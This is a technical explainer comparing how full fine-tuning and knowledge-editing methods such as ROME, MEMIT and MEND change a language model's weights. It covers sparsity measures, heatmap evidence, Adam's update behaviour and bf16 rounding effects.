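# Why fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights while ROME, MEMIT and MEND change few, and what this means for side effects

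## What do fine-tuning and knowledge editing change in a language model?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of these weights are in large matrices. Training stores a lot of factual knowledge in the weights, but some of it is wrong and some goes out of date. Training the whole model again is expensive, and fine-tuning and knowledge editing are cheaper ways to correct it. Fine-tuning briefly continues the training on new material. Knowledge editing, or model editing, computes a change to the weights that is meant to update particular facts and leave everything else as it was.

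Plots of the weight changes show that fine-tuning alters almost every weight it trains by a similar amount, while three well-known editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, mostly alter a few columns or layers. We need to know exactly what each method changes before we can conclude that the editors have found where a fact is stored, or that fine-tuning does more damage because its changes are spread out.

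### The MLP and its two matrices

GPT-style models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 layers. Each token passes through the stack as a vector. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each token's vector separately. The MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*), and the methods below mostly work on the MLPs.

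Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, the MLP computes

k = σ(W₁x),  v = W₂k

Here x is the token's vector. The first matrix, W₁, expands it, usually to four times its length. The function σ then acts on each number separately and suppresses most of the negative ones, which gives k. The second matrix, W₂, converts k to a vector of the original length, v, which the model adds to the token's vector. In GPT-2 XL, x has 1,600 numbers and k has 6,400, so a single W₂ holds 10.24 million weights, roughly 0.7% of the model.

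*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats W₂ as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1970s neural-network theory. The input k is a key, and the output v is the value W₂ returns for it. If the columns of K are many keys and the columns of V are the matching values, then W₂ is the matrix that minimizes the squared error between W₂K and V. In this view, the last token of "Pierre Curie" produces a key that represents Curie, and W₂ returns a value containing some of what the model has learned about him.

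The earlier view of Geva and colleagues is finer-grained. For them each row of W₁ is a key and each column of W₂ is its value, and the numbers in the vector k say how much of each column goes into the output. They sampled 160 such keys from a 16-layer model, and annotators found a recognisable pattern in the texts that activated each one most strongly. But a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 columns, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single column. So even on the column-by-column view, there is little reason to expect one fact to occupy one column. (Here "key" and "value" mean the whole vectors k and v, as in the ROME paper.)

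The MLPs in newer models have a third matrix, a gate, whose output multiplies that of the first before the result reaches the last matrix. The key-value reading still applies, with the gated product as the key and the last matrix returning the value. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this reading on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They found the MLP's own columns about as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to find interpretable features. This is fairly weak evidence about storage, because on one of their tests, which checks whether a few features suffice to detect a concept, the MLP of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.83, compared with 0.80 for a transformer with random weights.

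### The update matrix

Any method that alters a weight matrix W produces a new one, W', and the difference between them is the update matrix ΔW. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, compare methods in these terms:

W' = W + ΔW

ΔW has the same shape as W, and each of its entries is the change in one weight. If an edit changes only W₂ in one layer, the key k for a given text stays the same and the output becomes W₂k + ΔWk. All of the edit's effects on that text come from the term ΔWk, so even an update with large entries has no effect on a text if it maps that text's keys to zero.

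### Editing one fact

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defines knowledge editing formally. Given a model that predicts answer y for input x, the editor must find new weights under which the model predicts a different answer, a, for x and its paraphrases, and all unrelated predictions stay the same.

An example from the ROME paper can illustrate every method. The original fact is that Pierre Curie's area of work is physics, and the edit replaces physics with medicine. The new statement is deliberately false because a model may already give a true correction a fair probability, which makes the edit look easier than it is. A false statement normally starts with a low probability. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 such cases that many later studies use.

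Four measures recur, each with its own kind of test prompt:

- Edit success (also efficacy or reliability) concerns the edited statement itself. After "Pierre Curie's area of work is", the model should continue with "medicine".
- Paraphrase generalisation concerns other wordings. "Pierre Curie works in the field of" should also lead to "medicine".
- Locality (also specificity) concerns facts outside the edit. "Robert A. Millikan's area of work is" should get the same answer as before. Millikan was a physicist and the unedited GPT-2 XL describes him as an astronomer; a local edit leaves that mistake in place.
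- Fluency concerns longer text. The model continues "Pierre Curie often collaborated with", and the score measures how varied the two- and three-word sequences in the continuation are. It falls when the model writes "medicine medicine medicine".

Papers score these differently, so figures under the same name are often not comparable. The ROME paper counts a CounterFact edit as successful if "medicine" becomes more probable than "physics". In the unedited GPT-2 XL, the new answer is already more probable than the old one in 22.2% of cases. Zhang and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's actual output. For locality, the ROME paper takes subjects that share the old answer and checks that the old answer is still more probable than the new one, while Zhang and colleagues mostly check whether the model's answer is the same as before. The fluency formula detects only repetition, so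 varied, grammatical text on entirely the wrong subject can score well.

The standard test of edit success is also flawed, because it supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while checking each later one, and cuts the output off at the length of the target. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let the edited model write its own answer and had another model judge it. Across six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, average success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The methods ranged from 1.2% to 61.1%.

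### The methods

Fine-tuning all layers updates every weight in the model by gradient descent until "medicine" becomes the likely continuation. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, tried this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and dropped it because it performed poorly and disrupted the models' general abilities. In editing papers, "fine-tuning" usually means a narrower method.

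The ROME paper's plain baseline, FT, trains only W₂ in a single layer (layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, counting from 0, or layer 21 of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). It uses the Adam optimiser and stops once the loss is low enough. The MEND paper uses the name "FT" differently, for training the MLPs of the last three layers of GPT models.

FT+L, also from the ROME paper, adds a limit, ε, on how far each weight can move from its original value. After every step, it moves any weight that has exceeded the limit back within it. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used layer 0 and ε = 0.0005.

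FT-L comes from the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, which also introduced the benchmark KnowEdit. It trains the MLP of the single layer that ROME's locating step picks out. Its unusual loss uses only the prediction at the last token to raise the probability of all the answer's tokens at once.

FT-M trains the same layer as FT-L but uses a more ordinary loss, which scores each token of the answer in turn and does not score the prompt. On KnowEdit's set of recent Wikidata facts, with Llama-2-7b-chat, edit success was 55.75% for FT-L and 100% for FT-M. Yang and colleagues reran both methods on Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 in their fine-tuning study. FT-L's success stayed below 1% after 1,000 edits even with a better training schedule, which they attribute to its loss.

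FT+L and FT-L are therefore different baselines, and their results are not interchangeable. FT+L uses the plain FT loss with the limit ε, while FT-L uses a different loss and usually a different layer. They are easy to confuse because Zhang and colleagues credit FT-L to the ROME paper, and some sample texts in the ROME paper's appendix print "FT-L" instead of "FT+L".

All four single-layer baselines (FT on one layer, FT+L, FT-L and FT-M) change only one matrix, which leaves more than 99% of the weights in GPT-2 XL untouched. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this gives their fine-tuning baselines an advantage over blind optimisation. When a plot shows such a baseline changing "everything", this refers only to the weights in that matrix.

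To locate a layer to edit, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) adds noise to the subject's name, restores the model's internal states one at a time, and checks which ones bring back the right answer. It then computes a key for "Pierre Curie" and a value that makes the model output "medicine". Finally, it adds a matrix to W₂ in that layer so that W₂ maps the key to the value and its output for other keys changes as little as possible.

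MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 facts in a single edit (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022). Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli showed that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, which is to preserve the outputs for old keys while storing new ones (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024). Spreading the change over layers is a separate step that one can add to ROME or remove from MEMIT. Both are called locate-and-edit methods because they choose the layers said to hold a fact, then calculate a weight change for them.

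*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, a hypernetwork editor. MEND uses small auxiliary networks trained to turn the gradient fine-tuning would use into a different update. The training loss penalises changed predictions on unrelated inputs. For GPT models, the researchers chose the MLPs of the last three layers in advance instead of locating where a fact is stored. KnowledgeEditor, an earlier hypernetwork editor by De Cao and colleagues, learns which weights to change.

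### What "sparse" can mean

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ΔW is likely to be sparse, because an edit aims at one specific piece of knowledge. This sparsity hypothesis sounds natural, but in mathematics a sparse matrix is one whose entries are mostly zero, and discussions of editing use the word for several other properties as well:

- Few layers: ΔW is zero everywhere except in one layer or a handful.
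- Few columns: most of the squared size of ΔW lies in a few columns. The update is concentrated, though the other columns may change slightly.
- Few non-zero entries: most weights do not move at all. Only this is a sparse update in the strict sense.
- Low rank: ΔW is a sum of a few outer products, an outer product being the matrix that results from multiplying every number in one vector by every number in another.
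- Small norm: the overall size of the change, or its largest entry, is small. FT+L limits the largest entry but lets every weight in the matrix move.

A low-rank matrix need not be sparse. For example, the outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 4) has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank one, but none of its entries is zero. ROME's update is also a rank-one matrix. For GPT-2 XL, it is determined by two vectors with 8,000 numbers in total, but it can change all 10.24 million weights in the matrix it edits.

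Replacing (3, 4) with (3, 0.03) changes the rows to (3, 0.03) and (6, 0.06), so the first column holds 99.99% of the squared size. The update is now concentrated, but it still has rank one and no zeros. Dividing it by a thousand shrinks its norm without changing its rank, its number of zeros or how concentrated it is. By contrast, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.9% zeros but has the highest possible rank.

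De Cao and colleagues point out that even a minimal change in a model's weights may produce completely different outputs for many inputs. They therefore trained KnowledgeEditor to limit the change in the model's predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, rather than the change in its weights.

In real models too, an update can change a minority of the parameters but still reach most layers and have high rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined ten models after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs. Only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed appreciably, but the changes were spread across nearly every matrix of the model, and almost all the update matrices had nearly full rank.

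## What do the weight changes look like when they are compared?

The evidence that fine-tuning spreads weight changes widely while editing concentrates them comes mainly from heatmaps in two papers, from 2021 and 2024. The 2021 heatmaps compare whole matrices with one another, while the 2024 heatmaps show changes within matrices, so the results are different even though they look alike.

### Across a whole model

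De Cao and colleagues used BART base, a 139-million-parameter model that they had trained to answer factual questions from memory. Its encoder reads the question and its decoder writes the answer. For each type of weight matrix in each layer, they averaged the size of the updates, normalised the result and plotted it as one cell of a heatmap. They made heatmaps for fine-tuning all layers, for KnowledgeEditor and for the raw gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the new answer more likely.

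The gradient was largest in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer. Fine-tuning instead changed the whole model almost uniformly, which De Cao and colleagues attribute to the optimiser. KnowledgeEditor mainly changed a few matrices, which were not the ones with large gradients. Most were query and key matrices in the attention mechanism, which determine how much each token draws on the others. ROME and MEMIT change MLPs, so two methods whose changes both look sparse can still change quite different parts of a model.

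Nothing in KnowledgeEditor's training loss rewards sparse updates, and De Cao and colleagues suggest that the pattern may offer clues to how models encode facts. The editor's design may also contribute to it, though. For each matrix, KnowledgeEditor computes

ΔW = σ(η) · (A ⊙ G + B)

Here G is the gradient, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the editor's auxiliary networks produce A, B and η. The factor σ(η), which fine-tuning lacks, is a single number between 0 and 1 that scales the update to the entire matrix. When it is close to zero, the matrix barely changes, and a heatmap with one cell per matrix shows this sparsity.

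Similar heatmaps can also come from rather different updates. De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor with and without paraphrases and got similar heatmaps, but the average cosine similarity between the two versions' updates was only 0.183 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The average was 0.451 between fine-tuning and the gradient, and about −0.01 between KnowledgeEditor and fine-tuning. They caution that cosine similarity quickly falls to zero in a space this large. Two random directions in 100 million dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.0001, so 0.183 is far more than chance would produce.

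### Inside the edited matrices

Zhang and colleagues made similar plots for Llama-2-7b-chat after edits with FT-L, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. Darker cells mean larger changes. ROME and MEMIT concentrated the change in one or several columns of W₂. MEND's updates also looked sparse, while FT-L's covered the weights more evenly. Zhang and colleagues link this spread to FT-L's tendency to produce irrelevant text.

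In Llama 2 7B, W₂ has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, about 45 million weights. Changing one column affects how the model processes a text only if the matching number in the text's key is not close to zero, which is why the column pattern attracted attention.

But the fine-tuning in this comparison covers only one layer and uses FT-L's unusual loss, so it doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning of all of Llama 2 would change every layer equally. The BART heatmap covers all layers, but it averages over each matrix, which hides any dark columns within it. The common summary that fine-tuning changes almost every weight by a similar amount combines these two partial observations, which come from different models and different kinds of fine-tuning.

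In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ROME edits the fifth layer and MEND edits the last three, so some of the difference between their heatmaps could come from the layers rather than the methods.

Heatmap colours also hide the absolute size of an update, because a tiny update and a huge one can produce the same dark columns if each has its own colour scale. Zhang and colleagues give neither the size of the updates nor a figure for their sparsity. For Llama-2 7B, *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) reports the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). One ROME edit raised it from 117.05 to 117.12. This increase understates the size of the update, because a change perpendicular to the original matrix adds little to its norm. If ROME's update is perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives it a norm of about 4, or 3% to 4% of the original matrix's norm. After 1,000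 successive MEMIT edits, the norm of the edited matrix had risen from 116.57 to 9,291.

### Do the changed columns contain the new answer?

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the most changed columns contain. A column of W₂ has the same length as a token's vector, so multiplying it by the model's embedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For each edit, they scored the five most changed columns before and after the edit. Hit@50 is the share of cases in which the new answer is among the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and Hit@10 and Hit@1 use the top 10 and the top 1. They included only cases where all four methods had succeeded, drawn from the question-answering dataset ZsRE.

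MEND's Hit@50 was above 90% before the edit, and even its Hit@1 was above 90% afterwards. MEMIT's Hit@50 rose from 59.7% to 70.2%, while ROME and FT-L showed no increase. ROME therefore resembles FT-L, the diffuse method, on this test, although its heatmap resembles MEMIT's. All four methods had changed the model's answer in these cases, so an edit can evidently work without making the answer readable in the columns it changes most.

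The null result is less surprising given the form of ROME's update, an outer product that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes as uvᵀ. Each column of the update is u multiplied by one number from v, so looking at five columns mostly tests the same direction five times. That direction only has to make the later layers produce the answer and need not resemble the answer's own embedding.

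MEND may score highly because it finds the right neurons without a separate locating step, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the depth of its edits could explain the score equally well. MEND edits the last three of Llama 2's 32 layers, where the model has little processing left to do and its vectors are already close to the output vocabulary. ROME edits a layer with most of the model still after it. Scoring randomly chosen columns from the same layers would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include this control.

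### Measures of concentration

Measurements could answer most of the questions the heatmaps leave open. The natural measure of the column pattern is the share of the update's squared norm in its k most changed columns, and the natural measure of sparsity in the strict sense is the fraction of entries whose change exceeds some threshold.

Stable rank measures how concentrated a weight change is in a few directions, rather than in a few columns. Any matrix is a sum of outer products of perpendicular unit vectors, each scaled by a number called a singular value. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. It equals 1 if the whole change lies in one direction, and grows as the change spreads over more directions.

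The table works out the three measures for some artificial updates to a matrix the size of Llama 2's W₂.

| Update | Squared norm in top five columns | Entries above 1% of the largest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.05% | 96% | about 1,580 |
| Outer product with all entries equal | 0.05% | 100% | 1 |
| One column, changed evenly | 100% | 0.009% | 1 |
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 0.12% | 0.009% | 4,096 |

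The second and third updates have the same stable rank, but one heatmap would be dark all over and the other would show a single line. A ROME edit always has a stable rank of 1, so only the column share can show whether the edit is concentrated in a few columns.

The fraction of weights that count as changed depends heavily on the threshold. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.000001. By this measure, full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed 14.6% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, 27.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31.5% in Mistral-7B. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.00001 and typically finds that reinforcement learning leaves at least 70% of weights unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard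 deviation of the original weights in the same matrix. No weight in a 14-billion-parameter model moved that far after reinforcement learning that trained all its weights.

Number formats can distort the count even more. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) first fine-tuned small models with their weights stored in bf16, a common 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes. Between 77% and 98% of the weights did not change. With 32-bit storage, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. Claims that fine-tuning changes "few" or "nearly all" weights therefore mean little without the threshold and the number format.

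The same problem would affect ROME. If its update has the norm of 4 estimated above, and five columns hold 90% of the squared norm, the remaining entries would still change by about 0.0002 on average, which is 200 times *TopoTuner*'s threshold. Under that threshold, ROME would count as changing nearly every weight in the matrix, although its heatmap would show five dark lines.

### How diffuse is fine-tuning?

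Altaf's measurements, which compare each update with random noise of the same shape, suggest that fine-tuning is less diffuse than the heatmaps imply, at least in terms of directions. After instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones together still held most of its size. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise, and the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower. The share of singular values that were at least 1% of the largest was nearly the same, at 97% for the update and 99.6% for noise.

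Noise is a weak baseline, because trained weights are themselves far from random. Averaged over all matrices, the update was also more concentrated than the original weights, but in the matrix that corresponds to W₂, the two were equally concentrated.

Altaf also trained the models on Wikipedia text with its words shuffled, which leaves little to learn except word frequencies. This produced the most concentrated updates of all, with 9% of the squared norm in one direction for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 21% for SmolLM2-360M, so concentration did not depend on learning anything specific. These runs used well over a million tokens per pass through the data, so they may not represent the few steps of fine-tuning that change one fact.

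*Behemoth* (2026) comes closer to that case because it measures full fine-tuning on edits, using synthetic data. It counts the directions needed to capture 95% of the update. Training a single block (a layer with its attention and MLP) instead of all of them raised this number by up to 27% in one comparison, but training fewer blocks lowered it in another, sometimes tenfold. A heatmap of one fine-tuned layer therefore doesn't reliably show what the same layer would look like if the whole model were trained.

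### What recent work measures for targeted editors

Recent studies of ROME and MEMIT mostly report properties other than the column share. Li and Chu point out that the rank of a MEMIT update cannot exceed the number of facts in the batch. They also computed MEMIT updates for 500 edits on Llama-2 7B and found that setting 80% of the entries to zero did not hurt editing performance, whether they kept the largest 20% or a random 20%.

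Li and Chu call the updates intrinsically sparse for this reason, but the result with random deletion suggests that many entries contribute to an edit and most of them are redundant. If an edit depended on a few particular weights, a random fifth of the entries would usually miss most of them. The contributing entries could still lie in a few columns, since random deletion leaves about a fifth of every column in place.

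Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, look at the rows. For a single fact, they write the update of a method like MEMIT as

ΔW = r vᵀ

where r, the residual, is the difference between the output the edit requires and the current one, and v depends on the keys. Large entries in v produce dark columns, and large entries in r produce dark rows. Chen and colleagues add a penalty to MEMIT that pushes most entries of r towards zero, because they consider many of them unnecessary. A dark column in a heatmap may thus be full from top to bottom, with thousands of changed weights.

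In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether different edits occupy separable parts of a matrix. They took the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix and learned which entries to shrink to undo some edits and keep others. In GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, the partly reversed model still agreed with the edited model on 74% of the facts they meant to keep, compared with 21% when they deleted those directions. This suggests partial separation, but the evidence comes from the edited matrix W', not the change ΔW, and measures of the full matrix can miss important changes. Altaf added a random update to Qwen3-0.6B that was as large as the model's real post-training update. The effective rank of the weights, another count of directions, changed by only 0.5%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to about 5%.

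No one appears to have published column shares for fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT on the same layer of the same model. For a single ROME edit, u cancels out, so the share in the top five columns is the sum of the five largest squared entries of v divided by the sum of all its squared entries.

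## Why does fine-tuning change nearly every weight?

The diffuse pattern in the heatmaps comes mainly from how the optimiser transforms the gradient. For a single token, the starting gradient is a rank-one matrix, and most of its magnitude can lie in a few columns. Using more tokens, steps and trainable layers spreads the weight changes further.

### The gradient for one token

Suppose a layer computes v = W₂k for one token, and the loss is high when the new answer is improbable. Backpropagation produces an error vector δ, whose entries are the rates at which the loss rises with each entry of v. The weight in row i and column j affects only the i-th entry of v, in proportion to kⱼ, so its gradient is δᵢkⱼ. For the whole matrix this gives

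G = δkᵀ

which is an outer product. With several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one outer product per token. Mitchell and colleagues built MEND on this fact, because a network that reads δ and k needs far fewer inputs than one that reads the whole of G.

Column j holds a share kⱼ²/(k₁² + k₂² + …) of the gradient's squared size. The error vector cancels out of this ratio, so the gradient is exactly as concentrated across columns as the key is across its entries.

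In a small example, W₂ has two rows and four columns, the error is (1, −0.5) and the key is (2, 0.1, −0.05, 0). Plain gradient descent, or SGD, subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η from the weights. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, computes a very different update from the same gradient.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, row 1 | 2 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
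| Gradient, row 2 | −1 | −0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Share of squared update, SGD | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Adam's first step, row 1 | −η | −η | +η | 0 |
| Adam's first step, row 2 | +η | +η | −η | 0 |
| Share of squared update, Adam | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

### What Adam does to the gradient

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of its gradient and a running average s of its squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

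Δw = −η · m/√s

Adam subtracts η·m/√s from each weight, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradients, and s is a running average of their squares (with a tiny constant added to √s to prevent division by zero). At the first step, each average includes only one gradient, g. After Adam's standard correction for starting both averages at zero, m is g and s is g², so m/√s is 1 or −1 for any nonzero gradient. A weight with a gradient of 2 and a weight with a gradient of 0.025 therefore both move by about η.

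Adam's first step on one token is spread across the weights, but the update still has rank one, because the matrix of signs of δkᵀ is the outer product of the signs of δ and the signs of k.

Only the fourth column doesn't change, because its gradient is exactly zero. How often that happens in a real model depends on the activation function σ. ReLU turns every negative number into exactly zero, so the matching columns get no gradient from that token. GPT-2 uses GELU, which usually leaves a small negative number instead. The resulting gradient may be small, but Adam still makes a normal-sized update unless the gradient is well below the constant in Adam's denominator, typically 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 10⁻¹² would move its weight by only a ten-thousandth of η.

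De Cao and colleagues give this as the reason for their uniform BART heatmap. They fine-tuned with RMSProp, which had worked best among the optimisers they tried, at a learning rate of 0.00001, and stopped as soon as the answer changed or after 100 steps. RMSProp also divides by √s, but it divides the latest gradient instead of m. They explain that the adaptive learning rate initially discards the direction of the gradient, which starts to matter only after a couple of steps, and that most edits needed only one.

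Standard RMSProp lacks Adam's correction, so its first step is larger than η (ten times larger with a common setting), but it is the same size for every weight. After a single step, the average change would be nearly the same in every matrix, whatever the fact. The uniform colour therefore reflects how RMSProp works and is hardly any evidence of where BART stores facts.

The Adam step keeps the gradient's signs, so "discards the direction" is a slight exaggeration. In the example, the Adam step and the SGD step have a cosine similarity of 0.59. For a pure sign step, this similarity equals the mean absolute gradient divided by the root-mean-square gradient. De Cao and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.451 between fine-tuning and the gradient. A sign step would give this value if the root-mean-square gradient were 2.2 times the mean absolute gradient, which is plausible for a gradient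 with some very large entries.

After the first step, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign continues to move by about η per step, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves, so the update slowly becomes less uniform. The overall size of the gradient still has almost no effect on the step size, because multiplying every gradient by 1,000 multiplies both m and √s by 1,000. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) proves that with Adam's default settings no step can exceed 10η. Even an artificial sequence of 100,000 tiny gradients followed by large ones reached only 6.57η, and Miahi and Belilovsky expect realistic sequences to stay close to η.

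### More tokens, steps and layers

A second token, with error (0.5, 1) and key (0.1, 0, 1.5, 0.2), adds its gradient to that of the first. SGD now puts 63.5% of the squared update in column one and 35.7% in column three, while Adam puts exactly a quarter in each column. The signs of the summed gradient no longer form an outer product, so Adam's update has rank two.

The number of tokens that contribute depends on the layer. In the last layer, only the tokens whose predictions enter the loss have an error, so if "medicine" is a single token, there is only one outer product. In lower layers, attention lets earlier tokens influence the prediction, so every token of "Pierre Curie's area of work is" can contribute its own key.

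When SGD trains only W₂ in one layer, repeated steps on the same prompt don't raise the maximum rank of the update. Everything below W₂ is frozen, so the keys stay the same and each step adds another combination of them. A hundred steps on an eight-token prompt still produce an update of rank eight at most. Adam's update can exceed that rank because Adam rescales every entry separately. If the whole model trains, the keys change from step to step under either optimiser.

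Backpropagation computes a gradient for every layer that can influence the answer. In BART, the size of these gradients varied widely between layers. SGD would update each layer in proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam gives a layer with tiny gradients the same size of step as any other. In reinforcement learning runs on five models, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step.

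### How FT+L's limit affects the pattern

FT+L lets each weight move by at most ε, which makes the pattern of changes more uniform rather than more targeted.

For GPT-J, FT+L uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005 and limits each weight's change to 0.00005 in either direction. The first step would change nearly every weight by ten times the limit, so FT+L cuts these changes back to the limit. A weight then stays at its limit until Adam's average gradient changes sign, when a step of ordinary length takes it to the opposite limit. Most entries of ΔW are therefore 0.00005 or −0.00005. For GPT-2 XL, the learning rate and the limit are both 0.0005, so one step takes the weights just to the limit.

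The choice of limit matters here more than the choice of optimiser. Suppose we want the update that reduces the loss most, judging by the gradient alone:

- If the largest entry is limited, the best update moves every weight with a non-zero gradient all the way to the limit.
- If the sum of the squared entries is limited, the best update is proportional to the gradient, and so as concentrated as the keys.
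- If the sum of the absolute entries is limited, the best update changes only the weight with the largest gradient. In the example, this is the one in row one, column one.

Each of the three updates is small by its own measure. FT+L limits the largest change to any single weight, so even for a perfect optimiser, the efficient way to change the answer is to spread the update across many weights.

### How tiny changes add up

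An update with no entry above 0.00005 can still change the model's output a good deal. The i-th entry of the output changes by

Δvᵢ = ΔWᵢ₁k₁ + ΔWᵢ₂k₂ + …

This sum can be as large as ε · (|k₁| + |k₂| + …), and it reaches that size when all its terms have the same sign, as they do in Adam's first step on one token.

For the key (2, 0.1, −0.05, 0), the absolute values of the entries sum to only 2.15. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 entries. If their average absolute value were 0.1 (a round number for illustration), the sum would be about 1,638, and each entry of the output could move by 0.08, more than 1,600 times as far as any single weight has moved. An update to a single column, with a key entry of 2, would have to change each weight in that column by 0.04 to move the output as far.

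The small entries also change which other texts the update affects. Suppose a hypothetical second text has the key (0, 1, −1, 0), which overlaps with the first key only where that key is nearly zero. After an SGD step, the output for this second text changes by 3.7% as much as the output for the edited text. After an Adam step it changes by 93% as much, because Adam changes columns two and three by as much as column one. For keys whose signs are unrelated to the update, most of the terms in the output change would cancel. The effect on other texts therefore depends on how much real keys resemble one another in their small entries, which has to be measured and can't be inferred from the size of ΔW alone.

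### Reinforcement learning looks like an exception

The argument so far predicts that fine-tuning with Adam will change nearly every weight it trains. Published models mostly fit this prediction when the training was supervised, meaning that the model learned to reproduce given answers, as it does in an edit. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning left just 6% to 15% of the parameters unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of them. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that 2.3% were unchanged in a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on mathematics, although the changes were concentrated in the middle layers.

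Reinforcement learning changes far fewer parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86% of its parameters unchanged through more than 8,000 steps of it. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs with the seemingly unchanged parameters frozen. Between 90% and 94% of the parameters ended up within 0.00001 of their values in the full run, and test scores were as good or better. They suggest that the main cause of this sparsity is training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful outputs also changed few parameters, which supports this explanation.

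They found that the updates have nearly full rank. This means the updates are not exactly low-rank like ROME's, but most of the change could still be in a few directions. The fine-tuning updates that Altaf measured were also close to full rank, although a few directions were much stronger than the rest.

### Rounding hides many of the changes

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested the sparsity claim while looking for properties of an update that predict forgetting. In its runs, the sparsity came from training in bf16. Repeating the training in 32-bit format removed the sparsity, and the models performed identically to the bf16 ones.

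The bf16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Around 0.01, a typical weight size, the gap is about 0.00006. A change of less than half that gap rounds back to the old value. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of around 0.000003, so a weight of 0.01 would need about ten Adam steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

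The training set-up determines what happens to the smaller changes. Many programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate, and round only the copy that the model computes with. Miahi and Belilovsky describe this standard set-up and found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although nearly all the gradients were non-zero. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise explains that an update can change almost all the 32-bit weights while leaving about 99% of the rounded (bf16) weights the same.

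Without a master copy, the changes are permanently lost. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured this in models that control robots. At each check, at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights were lost. When the smaller model was trained with a 32-bit copy, at most 0.2% of its weights stayed the same in a step. These models were learning from demonstrations, so rounding can make supervised fine-tuning look sparse as well. Altaf's results also suggest this, since most of the weights in those small language models stayed the same in bf16.

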